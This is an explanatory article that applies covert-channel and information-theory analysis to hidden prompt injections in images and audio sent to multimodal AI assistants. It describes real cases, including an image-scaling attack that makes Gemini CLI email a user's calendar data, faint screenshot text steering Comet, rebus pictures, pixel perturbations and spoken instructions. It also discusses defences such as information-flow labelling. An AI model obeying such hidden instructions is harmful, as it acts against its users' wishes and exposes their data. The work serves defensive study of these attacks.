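# Measuring how much hidden instruction images and audio can carry into AI models

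## What are hidden instructions, and how is information counted in bits?

A hidden instruction is content in an image or audio recording that an AI model follows as a command, although the user neither intended nor noticed it. The problem has grown with assistants that process images and audio and act on their users' accounts. From the 1970s to the 1990s, evaluators of secure computer systems dealt with a similar problem. They searched for covert channels, which are communication paths that let information move in violation of a system's security policy, and estimated in bits how much each path could carry. Making similar estimates for images and audio requires some understanding of how a model takes them in and what a bit measures.

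*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user gives the assistant a harmless-looking picture. The software shrinks the picture before the model receives it, and the smaller version contains text that was unreadable in the original. The model follows the text as an instruction, collects data from the user's Google Calendar and emails it to the attacker. Gemini CLI shows no preview, so the user never sees the smaller version. The theft also required a permissive setup, in which the researchers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that lets programs operate other apps, under a default configuration that approved every action without asking.

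An image can carry hidden instructions without the resizing trick. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, October 2025) describes a simpler attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib work for Brave, a competing browser company. In their demonstration, an image on a web page contained text in a colour so faint against its background that a person would miss it. The user took a screenshot of the page and asked the assistant, "Who is the author?" Comet passed the faint text to the model along with the question, and the model acted on both. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the demonstration on his weblog.

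These are cases of prompt injection, an attack in which instructions inside the material a model processes change what the model does. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will retrieve or receive, without typing anything to the model. According to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), Bagdasaryan and colleagues then extended the idea to images and audio clips.

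### How pictures and sound reach a language model

A language model processes a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. For text, a program splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one vector for each token. *OmniSIFT* (2026) describes the typical design for images and audio. An encoder for each medium turns the input into vectors, a projector converts these to the language model's format, and the language model processes the result together with the text.

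Gemma 4, a family of models whose weights Google publishes, is a useful example because its documentation is detailed. The user or developer picks a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 vision tokens, the vectors that represent the image. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, the software resizes the image to fit the budget and cuts it into up to nine patches per token, so a budget of 280 allows up to 2,520 patches. In most versions, a patch is a square 16 pixels wide. The encoder processes the patches, and the system averages each block of three by three into one vision token, which therefore covers 48 by 48 pixels of the resized image. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 12 billion parameters that has no encoder and instead maps patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model's vector space with a single matrix multiplication.

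Other companies use different patch sizes. Claude's patches are 28 pixels wide, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, and the example in OpenAI's *image cost calculator* implies patches of 32. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches for OpenAI's model and 1,369 vision tokens for Claude, while Gemma 4 never uses more than 1,120. Large pictures are shrunk first, so a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels becomes 2,576 by 1,449 on recent Claude models. Resizing matters for security because it determines which features of a picture survive, and Trail of Bits exploited it to create features that were not visible before. Claude also receives none of an image file's metadata, such as a caption field, so an instruction has to be in the pixels to reach the model this way.

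Sound goes through a similar process. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the report on a Korean model that handles text, images and speech, describes software that resamples a recording to 16,000 values a second. The software then computes the strength of 128 frequency bands in 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. The encoder condenses these measurements into 25 vectors a second. The model also receives a stream of audio tokens, which each cover 40 milliseconds and come from a finite set, as text tokens do. Gemma 4 also works in 40-millisecond chunks but keeps only continuous vectors. According to Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, Gemini uses 32 tokens for each second of audio and merges stereo into one channel, which removes any difference between left and right.

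*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the last step, in which the model's answer is a function of the text vectors and the image vectors joined end to end. Injection works because nothing in that operation labels one part as instructions and the other as material to look at. Chat systems do insert special markers that show where a turn begins and ends, but a picture the user attaches normally sits inside the user's own turn. Developers can train a model to distrust commands it finds in pictures, but this learned behavior may fail on an input unlike those in training.

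A reliable label of origin would help but would not settle every case. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out what the document says. Inspecting the document, or a picture of it, cannot show which applies, because that depends on what the user wants.

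### The four routes

Attackers have four main ways of putting an instruction into an image or a recording.

- **Readable text.** A typographic attack writes the instruction in the picture in letters that the model can read, often too small, faint or distorted for a person to notice. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reported that near-invisible text of this kind steered models from OpenAI and Anthropic.
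- **Steganographic data.** The attacker encodes the instruction in the image or audio data so as to conceal its presence, and some later step or the model itself has to recover it.
- **Adversarial perturbations.** A computer calculates small changes to many pixels or sound values that push the model towards a chosen behaviour. The image need not contain any words. Zhang and colleagues used such changes to give a model's answers a positive or negative slant while the answers still described the picture.
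- **Hidden audio.** The instruction travels in a sound that the listener does not hear as a command. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) examines stealthy injections of this kind against AI agents.

These categories overlap. The calendar theft hid its message in the pixel values of a large picture, as steganography does, but the model received it as ordinary readable text.

Chang and colleagues separate two properties that the word "hidden" tends to conflate: whether the user's view shows the content at all, and whether a person could understand it once it was visible. Faint text is hidden only in the first sense, since raising the contrast would expose a plain sentence. A perturbation can be hidden in both senses, because magnifying it yields a pattern that means nothing to a human reader. As a defence, a preview of what the model receives would have exposed the text in the calendar case,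 but it would do little against a perturbation.

### Bits, entropy and capacity

The mathematics for measuring such channels comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 work. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994), a US Naval Research Laboratory paper, explains it for people who evaluate secure systems.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, so it carries 3 bits; in general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. When the options are not equally likely, an expected one carries less than a surprising one. An outcome with probability P(x) carries −log₂ P(x) bits, which is zero if it was certain to happen. The average over all outcomes is the entropy:

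H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

Now let X be what a sender puts into a channel and Y what comes out at the other end. Noise may have altered the message, so the receiver who knows Y may still be unsure about X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) measures this remaining uncertainty. It is zero when the output reveals the input exactly, and it equals H(X) when the output has nothing to do with the input. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty that the transmission removed:

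I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The sender cannot change the noise but can choose how often to send each symbol. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any such choice achieves:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions of X

The standard example is the binary symmetric channel. The sender transmits a 0 or a 1, and with a probability of 20% the channel flips it. Suppose the sender uses both symbols equally often, so that H(X) is 1 bit. A receiver who sees a 1 knows that the sender transmitted a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. The uncertainty left over is

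H(X|Y) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

and the capacity is 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits per use. One might have expected 0.8, since four symbols in five arrive intact. The loss is larger because the receiver does not know which ones are wrong. A channel that visibly dropped a fifth of the symbols, and delivered the rest correctly, would indeed carry 0.8 bits. At an error rate of 50% the output is pure chance and the capacity is zero.

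The amount of information that gets through also depends on how often the sender uses each input. If the sender transmits a 1 nine times in ten over the same channel, H(X) is 0.469 bits. Of these, 0.364 remain uncertain after reception and only 0.105 get through. Sending 0 and 1 equally often gets the most information through this channel, which is why its capacity is 0.28 bits.

Shannon proved that suitable codes can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity, and that no code can do so above it. These codes may have to be very long. Capacity describes sustained traffic, and Moskowitz and Kang warned that a channel with zero capacity can still deliver a short message perfectly. This matters for hidden instructions, which are short. They also objected to security evaluators writing "bandwidth" when they meant capacity, since in engineering bandwidth is a range of frequencies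 in hertz. In work on covert channels, "bandwidth" means an information rate in bits.

### From tokens to bits

Researchers who study attacks on language models usually measure a payload, the information an attacker is trying to deliver, in tokens. The conversion to bits depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 131,072 (2¹⁷) entries, a token carries at most 17 bits, and a 20-token instruction carries at most 340. Gemma 4's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, which raises the maximum to about 18 bits per token. Sending 340 bits through the binary symmetric channel above, at 0.28 bits per use, would take more than 1,200 uses.

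The figure of 340 is an upper bound, and real instructions carry less. A token averages 17 bits only if every entry in the vocabulary is equally likely to come next, but grammar, idiom and context make some tokens very probable. If one token has a probability of one half and all the others share the rest equally, the average information falls to 9.5 bits. The likely token, if it appears, carries only one bit. Much of a fluent sentence is predictable from what came before, so its entropy is far below the bound.

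A second reason to expect less is that an attacker can word the same order in hundreds of ways, and the choice of wording adds bits to the text without changing its effect. If the attacker is only choosing among 1,024 equally likely actions, the choice of action contains 10 bits, whether the instruction is five tokens long or fifty.

The conversion also works only for tokens from a finite vocabulary. A vision token in Gemma 4 is a list of continuous numbers, so its capacity can't be calculated as the logarithm of a vocabulary size. The number of bits in an instruction also doesn't measure how much harm it can do. In one test Davison described, a developer asked a model for a basic information page on a website, and a hidden instruction made the model add a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. If the attacker's only decision was whether to plant that instruction, the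 decision contained at most 1 bit.

### What a success rate leaves out

Most published studies of these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In a typical study, *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo photographs containing text in colours that blended with the background, without an accompanying question. The best configuration succeeded in 64% of trials. They had also compared twelve versions of the command in conspicuous lettering, but the goal was always to make the model print a predetermined output instead of its usual description.

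This is good evidence that the attack works on that model, but we can learn very little from it about capacity. The intended output did not vary, so H(X), as defined above, was zero, and the mutual information would have been zero even at a success rate of 100%. If we also count the attacker's option of leaving a picture alone, the maximum rises to 1 bit per picture. The photographs may well have been able to carry much more, but we can't find that out from an experiment with one message.

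An attack that succeeds less often can still deliver more information. An attack that always works but lets the attacker choose between only two actions delivers 1 bit per picture. Another attack can request any of about a million actions (2²⁰, or 20 bits) but works only half the time, and when it fails, the model visibly does its normal job. It delivers about 10 bits per picture on average. The slanted answers of Zhang and colleagues are nearer the low end of this range. An attacker who could reliably impose any one of eight slants would deliver 3 bits per picture, however many words the model then wrote.

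To measure information, a tester has to vary the instruction, drawing it from a known set and recording what the model does in each trial. The tester then estimates the probability of every response to every instruction and calculates mutual information from those probabilities. Larger sets require more trials because each instruction needs enough of its own, which may be part of the reason success rates are so much more common.

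The tester must also decide what counts as the output, Y. A model may read an instruction in a picture correctly and repeat it to the user, but refuse to carry it out. In that case, the whole message has arrived if Y is the model's transcription, but possibly none of it has if Y is the model's action. A capacity figure for an image means little unless the reader knows which output was measured.

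## Is a hidden instruction a covert channel?

Computer scientists first studied covert channels as leaks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs another party's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer wants to be sure that the service passes nothing on to its owner, which Lampson called the confinement problem. The service can leak data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file in the owner's directory, but also in less obvious ones. It can encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It can also vary the machine's speed by alternating between computing and reading or writing data, and a second program on the same machine can pick up the message from those changes.

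Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for the last kind, a path that nobody intended for information at all, and called the bill a legitimate channel. The US Department of Defense adopted a broader meaning in the Orange Book, its criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, in the Orange Book, defines a covert channel as any channel that a process can exploit to "transfer information in a manner that violates the system's security policy".

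Millen (1999), in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalled a typical case in which a process with access to secrets can use up a disk quota, and a process without access can detect whether the quota is full. Each exchange carries one bit, and the two processes can repeat it. The channel existed even though Millen had just proved that the system's kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard secrecy policy. An engineering bulletin on Multics, an early time-sharing system, describes the same technique with a shared table as the classic storage channel.

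In these cases, the attacker has a program at each end and uses them to send secrets out. A hidden instruction travels in the other direction, to the victim's own assistant.

### The inward direction

Evaluators did consider channels that run inward. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, which the US National Computer Security Center published for vendors and evaluators, wrote that covert channels matter equally for secrecy and integrity. An integrity policy forbids less trusted sources from influencing more trusted data or actions. The usual model is Ken Biba's, from 1977. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise it in two rules: a program may not read data below its integrity level without dropping to that level, and it may not write to anything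 above its level.

Gligor's example is a company's payment system with two integrity levels. A trusted user logs in at the higher level and starts an accounts-payable application, which prints payees' names on signed check paper. The user's input, the application and the printer are all at the higher level. But nobody has verified the application's code, which may contain a Trojan horse, a malicious program inside a useful one. The Trojan horse sends a message to a process that an untrusted user runs at the lower level. The policy allows this message because information may flow from the higher level to the lower one. The message starts a covert channel in the opposite direction, through which the untrusted user sends forbidden input. The untrusted user can then control the application and have it print checks that the company never meant to issue.

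Gligor considered it impractical to require, as a general rule, that applications such as a payment application contain only verified code, because trusted systems were meant to run untrusted applications safely.

The payment system case closely resembles the calendar theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated. In both, someone with no authority over an account got an authorized program to act on it, using input that should have had no such influence. But the payment system had a policy to violate, the policy closed the path that the illegal input took, and the receiving program contained the attacker's code. The assistant lacks or may lack these three features.

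### A permitted path

When a user attaches a picture, the assistant is supposed to read it. In Lampson's terms the picture is a legitimate channel, like the bill. It is also not a covert channel under the strictest definition in the National Computer Security Center's guide, which comes from a 1990 paper by Tsai and colleagues. Under that definition, a potential communication between two parties is covert if and only if the policy model makes any communication between them illegal. A picture that may legally inform the model is therefore not a covert channel, whatever it contains.

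Millen called such cases information hiding, as distinct from covert channels. Two processes that use a covert channel are forbidden to communicate at all, but do so by affecting something they share. In information hiding, the parties are allowed to communicate, but a censor restricts the subject, so they hide forbidden content in permitted content. Millen's standard example was a secret message in the two lowest-order bits of each pixel in a picture. This is also the textbook form of a steganographic instruction, except that the receiver is a model.

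Moskowitz, Chang and Newman (2002), in *Capacity Is the Wrong Paradigm*, described two further differences between covert channels and steganography. A steganographic message has failed once somebody notices it, but a covert channel need not be concealed. The disk-quota signal violates the policy even if an administrator watches the quota change. Analysts also assume that a covert channel can run indefinitely, so a long-run rate in bits per second describes it well, whereas the carrier limits the size of a steganographic message. Moskowitz et al. therefore preferred to judge steganography by payload, detectability and robustness together. A hidden instruction resembles a steganographic message in both respects. The faint text in the Comet demonstration worked because the user did not see it, and a single screenshot has a fixed number of pixels.

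The Orange Book's wording is looser than the 1990 definition, however. It covers a transfer "in a manner" that violates the policy, which can include misuse of an open path. For example, a policy might let a picture inform a model's answer but not determine its actions. Developers have often failed to make this distinction. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined security advisories for a framework that connects a model to chat services, files and tools. Four advisories concerned text that reached the model by routes such as Slack channel metadata, log headers and file paths. The developers had treated these routes as sources of information and had not considered that they could carry instructions.

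### A receiver that has agreed to nothing

The attacker writes Gligor's Trojan horse, and so can program it to read the channel at the right time and decode what arrives. Millen likewise listed the need for a cooperating receiver among the things that make covert channels hard to exploit. An AI assistant is not set up in advance to cooperate with the attacker. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, describes the model as a randomised component that need not be malicious, and that an adversary reaches through what the model observes.

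This difference matters less for a security proof than one might expect. Evaluators assumed a Trojan horse because they could not rule one out in unverified code, and nobody can currently verify that a model will ignore commands in its input. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the corresponding assumption about agents. In its formal model, the attacker chooses which content the language model treats as an instruction and when it obeys, and an obeyed instruction may draw on all the private data in the agent's memory. Even so, Dongol proved that an agent with a fixed plan leaks nothing extra to an attacker who sees only the content and order of its messages. The result requires the system to permanently revoke every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof covers injections that each trigger a single call, with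 the times at which the model obeys fixed in advance.

The designer of a covert channel writes both the encoder and the decoder, and can come close to capacity with a good code. An attacker hiding an instruction has to rely on whatever decoding the model happens to perform, and must find out by experiment what that is. An upper bound that assumes a decoder built to match the encoder is still valid, but demonstrated rates may be far below it.

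### The missing policy

The third and most serious difference is that covert channel analysis presupposes a mandatory policy, one that the system enforces regardless of what users want or what their programs try to do. Gligor stated that the notion of a covert channel is irrelevant to discretionary policies, in which users decide who may access their data and their programs act with their permissions. Such a system cannot determine whether a program that sends out a user's file is doing what the user wants. Since the program can leak the file openly, it makes little sense to ask whether it could also leak it covertly.

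Most assistants follow the discretionary pattern. The calendar theft used only permissions the assistant already had, so it went against the user's wishes without breaking any rule the system enforced.

Information-flow control can supply such a rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels all data an agent handles as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is labeled untrusted. FIDES checks the labels before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message. *Flowsh* (2026) summarizes the policy as permitting an action only if the model based its decision "exclusively on inputs from trusted sources".

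Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague. An ordinary agent reads the emails, which makes its context untrusted, so the policy blocks the forwarding. FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can then tell the software to send the contents without having read them, so its decision stays trusted. If the plan depends on the emails' contents, a second model without tools can read them and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

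Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without the policy, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With it, no genuine injection succeeded against any agent they tried. But the policy also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the ordinary agent completed, from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 75% to 37% in office work. Under the same policy, FIDES completed 52.5% and 59%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and a simple label can't distinguish that request from an attack.

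FIDES tracks direct flows of data. Its guarantee does not cover what an observer may learn from timing or from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, the stronger property under which secrets have no effect at all on what an outsider sees, too restrictive for useful agents. Dongol agrees, and gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability, and so by design tells anyone who sends a request something private. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan but never obeys untrusted content, and counts only the leaks that the reference agent lacks. This works for leaks, but Dongol's model does not cover injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, or agents whose model chooses every step as it goes.

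### Labelling a picture

Labels are reliable only if their starting values are correct. FIDES trusts the user's messages by default, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that this fails when an attacker gets the user to paste in untrusted content. The Comet attack fits that description because the user supplied the screenshot, so under the default label its faint text would count as the user's own words. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) proposes labeling an image's origin when software decodes it, and binding the label cryptographically so that it survives when one agent passes material to another.

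A single label for a whole screenshot is too coarse, because a screen mixes an application's own buttons with other people's messages. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, apply Biba's model region by region. Their system hides the entire screen from the planning model and uncovers only the parts that rules mark as trusted. In a test on 160 labelled screens, no free text from outsiders got through, but the system hid between 62% and 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the model that wrote the rules. The protected agent completed 31% or 39% of 36 ordinary tasks without attacks, depending on the planning model, compared with 58% for an unprotected agent.

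The loss can be smaller. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, report a drop from 55.1% to 53.6% on 400 web tasks. They wrote the labelling rules by hand for four websites and assumed that these rules caught everything an attacker could control, so the result is stronger evidence about working with good labels than about obtaining them.

### How labels spread

Even correct labels cause problems over time, because untrusted status spreads. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this "label creep" in simulated teams of agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Each task was a random network of tool calls, usually 20, in which some calls depended on the results of others. Certain calls introduced a restrictive label. An agent that received labelled material permanently took on the label and passed it along with everything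 it sent from then on. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

Four of the 20 calls introduce labels, so that share can't fall below 20%. Part of the rest depended on how the agents were arranged, though no arrangement stopped the spread. When all messages went through a central coordinator, the loss was about 5 percentage points higher than when agents that needed to communicate could do so directly, because the coordinator picked up labels and spread them. A ring added about 3 points. Across nine arrangements, denser direct connections went with lower loss (a correlation of −0.96), but more connections also mean more traffic to monitor. Larger teams lost less, as did teams that gave the label-introducing tools to a few specialised agents.

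These figures come from a worst-case simulation that did not include a language model. A policy might block a call that runs under a restrictive label, so the measure is a proxy for failed tasks. The simulated labels represented sensitivity, but untrusted status spreads by the same rule. Gregory and colleagues also left out any way of lowering a label, and concluded that designers will need one. For integrity, this is called endorsement, which means that the system accepts a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

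### What carries over

A hidden instruction in a picture is best described as information hiding over a permitted path. It is also a covert channel, in the Orange Book's sense, if it bypasses an integrity policy that the system enforces. For an assistant with no such policy, "covert channel" is only an analogy, and the first task is to decide what a picture is allowed to influence.

Mutual information is defined for both permitted and forbidden paths, but the quantity worth measuring differs. An evaluator of a disk-quota channel could count every bit, since none should have passed. A picture is meant to affect the answer, so the relevant measure is its influence on actions that the user's request did not allow it to affect.

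Lampson's fallback of bounding a channel's capacity when closing it is impractical transfers less well to hidden instructions. Slowing a leak protects a long document because exposing it takes longer, but an attacker may need to send very little data to deliver an instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data, because this limits the influence to 1 bit. Seip and colleagues object that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent onto a harmful branch of its plan. Whether one bit is enough depends on which branches the plan contains, and a capacity figure doesn't include that information.

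## How do evaluators find the channels in a system?

An evaluator has to find a channel before estimating its capacity. Designers rarely build covert channels on purpose, so evaluators have no list to start from. According to Gligor, they look for three things: a variable inside the trusted part of the system, an operation that lets one program change it, and an operation that lets another program detect the change. In the disk-quota channel, these are the record of free space, an operation that uses up space, and a request for more space.

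### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), organised this search as a table and demonstrated it on a toy system in which processes (running programs) share files. A process can write, read, lock, unlock, open or close a file, and check whether it is locked or open. It must lock a file before writing to it and open it before reading. No process can lock a file that another has open. The analysis has four steps.

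1. List every operation, and every attribute of the things that processes share. A file's attributes include its contents, whether it is locked, which process locked it, and its "in-use set", the processes that have it open.
2. Mark each attribute that an operation reads with an R and each one that it modifies with an M. Writing to a file involves checking whether it is locked and by whom, so both of those attributes get an R. The contents get an M.
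3. Add the indirect readings, a step called transitive closure. Writing depends on whether the file is locked, and locking depends on whether anyone has the file open. A write can therefore reveal something about the in-use set without reading it, and the analyst adds an R there. This continues until no new marks appear.
4. Take the attributes that have both an R and an M, and ask of each R whether a process could use it to receive information that the policy forbids.

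Kemmerer allowed four answers to the last question. The two processes may already have a legal way to communicate (L), there may be nothing useful to learn (N), or the sender and receiver may be the same process (S). Otherwise, the entry is a potential channel (P). The table gives the answers for three attributes, with a row for each operation through which a receiver might notice a change.

| Operation | Which process locked the file | In-use set | Whether the file is locked |
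|---|---|---|---|
| Write | S | N | S |
| Read | L | S | L |
| Lock | N | P | P |
| Unlock | S | N | S |
| Open | L | N | L |
| Close | L | N | L |
| Ask if locked | N | N | P |
| Ask if open | N | P | N |

Two more attributes, the file's contents and the process's buffer, produced only S entries. Four of the 28 entries were therefore potential channels.

In one of them, a process that is allowed to read a certain file opens it to send a 1, or leaves it closed to send a 0. A second process, which is allowed to write to the file but not read it, tries to lock it. The attempt fails if the file is open, so the second process learns the bit. Kemmerer noted that finding such a scenario takes imagination and insight into the system, and that the method does not guarantee finding every channel.

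*Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, limits the method to storage channels, in which the sender changes a stored value. But Kemmerer extended it to a timing channel by adding a clock and an operation that lets a process give up the processor early. The analyst still had to work out how two processes could signal by varying the length of their turns on the processor.

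### Following flows through a program

Syntactic flow analysis starts from source code or a formal specification, and software can carry out much of it. Gligor explains that each kind of statement has a rule for how information moves. The assignment a := b moves information from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also moves information from v to w, because someone who sees w may be able to tell which branch ran, even though the statement never copies v.

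A secrecy policy requires the destination to have at least as high a security level as the source, so the assignment gives the formula

level(a) ≥ level(b)

For an integrity policy, the inequality is reversed, because untrusted data must not flow into trusted data. A tool combines the formulas along each path through the program and passes them to a theorem prover. If the prover can't prove a formula, the flow may be illegal, and a person has to examine it.

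Most of the flows examined were harmless. For SCOMP, a secure computer system from Honeywell, 68 formulas could not be proved, but only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a twenty-line program, and only one was real.

Many of these false alarms arose because the method requires a fixed security level for every variable, while the level of many operating system variables depends on which process is using them. In Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with mandatory access controls, syntactic analysis would flag a flow through a message-queue variable even though the code checks permissions before that flow can occur. Tsai and colleagues avoided such false alarms by applying the policy only once they knew the levels, but doing this by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

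### Removing one user's inputs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, also objected that flow techniques leave analysts with many cases that cannot occur. They instead started by stating which users must not affect which others, and then tried to prove that the system meets those requirements. One user is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does changes what the second sees.

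The definition compares two histories. Let w be a sequence of inputs from all users, ending with one from user Y, and let Y(w) be the response Y gets to that last input. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of user X's inputs removed. X is noninterfering with Y if

Y(w) = Y(w/X), for every possible sequence w

Suppose X fills the disk and Y then asks for space. Y gets an error message, but would have gotten the space if X had done nothing. The two responses differ, so X interferes with Y. The definition also covers delayed signals because it removes all of X's inputs, not just the latest.

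Nobody can check every possible sequence of inputs. Goguen and Meseguer later proved the "unwinding theorem", which lets evaluators check a condition on single steps instead. Two states are equivalent for Y if Y cannot tell them apart, now or after any further inputs. X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X leaves the system in a state that is equivalent, for Y, to the previous one.

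Evaluators who use the theorem must formally describe the system's states and what Y can see of them. Millen recalled that analysts who did not find the best description of Y's view ended up with false flows again. Evaluators used noninterference to discover channels in LOCK, a secure kernel, but Gligor thought applying it by hand to a large system might be impractical.

### Potential and real channels

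These methods examine a description of a system, so they identify only potential channels. A potential channel is real only if someone can find a sequence of operations that sends a message through it on the running system.

Gligor gives two examples from Unix. The operations for reading and writing a file call the same internal function, with a setting that selects between them. Analyzing that function reveals some flows that occur only when the setting is "write", so a program that calls the read operation can never trigger them. In the second example, a sender can signal by filling up the system's table of open files. The operation that starts a new process also changes this table, but it only raises a count in an existing entry, so it can't be used to fill the table.

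A description can also leave channels out. According to Millen, programmers disliked writing formal specifications, and Kemmerer's matrix was more popular partly because an analyst could fill it in from a summary of commands. Millen did not recommend doing so, and Gligor reports a case in which a matrix based on manuals left out many operations. Analysts used the Xenix reference manuals to fill in a matrix for three internal variables of the file system, then compared it with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for operations that the manuals connected to the variables, more than half of the R and M marks came only from the source code.

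Kemmerer had anticipated a case of this. The toy system's English description lets any number of processes have a file open, but a real program might have room for only a few. A process that reached the limit would learn something about the others.

Missing a channel is more serious than raising a false alarm, because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm later but won't examine a channel that is not on the list. The Orange Book did not require a source code search at class B2, the lowest class where it required covert channel analysis, but Gligor recommended one.

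### Where instructions enter a multimodal model

Researchers have mostly found routes into multimodal models by building attacks that work, rather than by searching a description of the system. They have found them at several points between the original file and the model's answer.

**Image resizing.** The calendar theft worked because the model received a smaller picture that differed from the one the user saw. Trail of Bits demonstrated the same kind of attack on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displays the full-size picture, so a user who checks the screen doesn't see what the model received. Resizing software differs between systems, so the researchers first had to identify what each one used. They recommended limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures,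 and showing users what the model receives whenever software transforms a picture.

The attack depends on how far the software shrinks the picture. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures, 512 pixels wide, with instructions worked into textured scenes such as foliage and fabric. They asked four commercial models to describe each picture and report any text in it. An attack counted as successful if the model missed the instruction at full size but recovered it from a smaller version. On average, this happened for 58.75% of pictures at a width of 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

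Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a width of 64 pixels is a stress test. Even Gemma 4's smallest budget, 70 vision tokens, covers roughly 400 by 400 pixels. But the low rates at larger sizes apply only to this way of making pictures. Trail of Bits tailored its pictures to each system's resizing software, and those attacks worked on products in ordinary use.

**Visible text.** A model can also pick up an instruction from text in the scene. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, by a team that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, describes a photograph of a person wearing a T-shirt with a line of code on it. The model treated the line as a programming request and wrote the program.

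**Symbolic pictures.** The same team showed that pictures without words can carry an instruction. They gave models a row of pictures that works like a rebus, a puzzle in which images stand for words. A printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, world". Other rows led models to read or delete a file. A filter that searches text in images for suspicious words would find nothing in these pictures. NVIDIA reported no success rates for these demonstrations, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably.

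Small changes to pixels can also act through the encoder. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), altering only the image makes a model carry out a different task from the one the user typed.

An assistant may use **attached tools** to extract text or data from a file, and the output then reaches the model as text. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes altered video transcripts that carry instructions, and a broader class of attacks in which an instruction becomes active only when the system converts one medium into another. A tool that unpacked data from the low-order bits of pixels would be a similar case. No public study seems to focus on tools that decode files, so this route is the least documented.

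The simplest audio attack uses ordinary speech. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) models an attacker who inserts a synthesised spoken instruction anywhere in a recording and leaves the rest unchanged. Anyone who listened to the whole recording could hear the instruction. Processing such as resampling might also make what the model receives differ from what a person hears, as resizing does for pictures. In a 2025 talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, Trail of Bits named audio transformations as another entry point.

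A potential channel may not be a real one, because a model that reads an instruction may not obey it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that models were 2 to 300 times less likely to act on an instruction in an image than on the same instruction given as text, although they read the image perfectly. When Zhao and colleagues placed their pictures on web pages, agents noticed more hidden instructions, but the attacks changed the agents' behaviour in only about 4% of cases.

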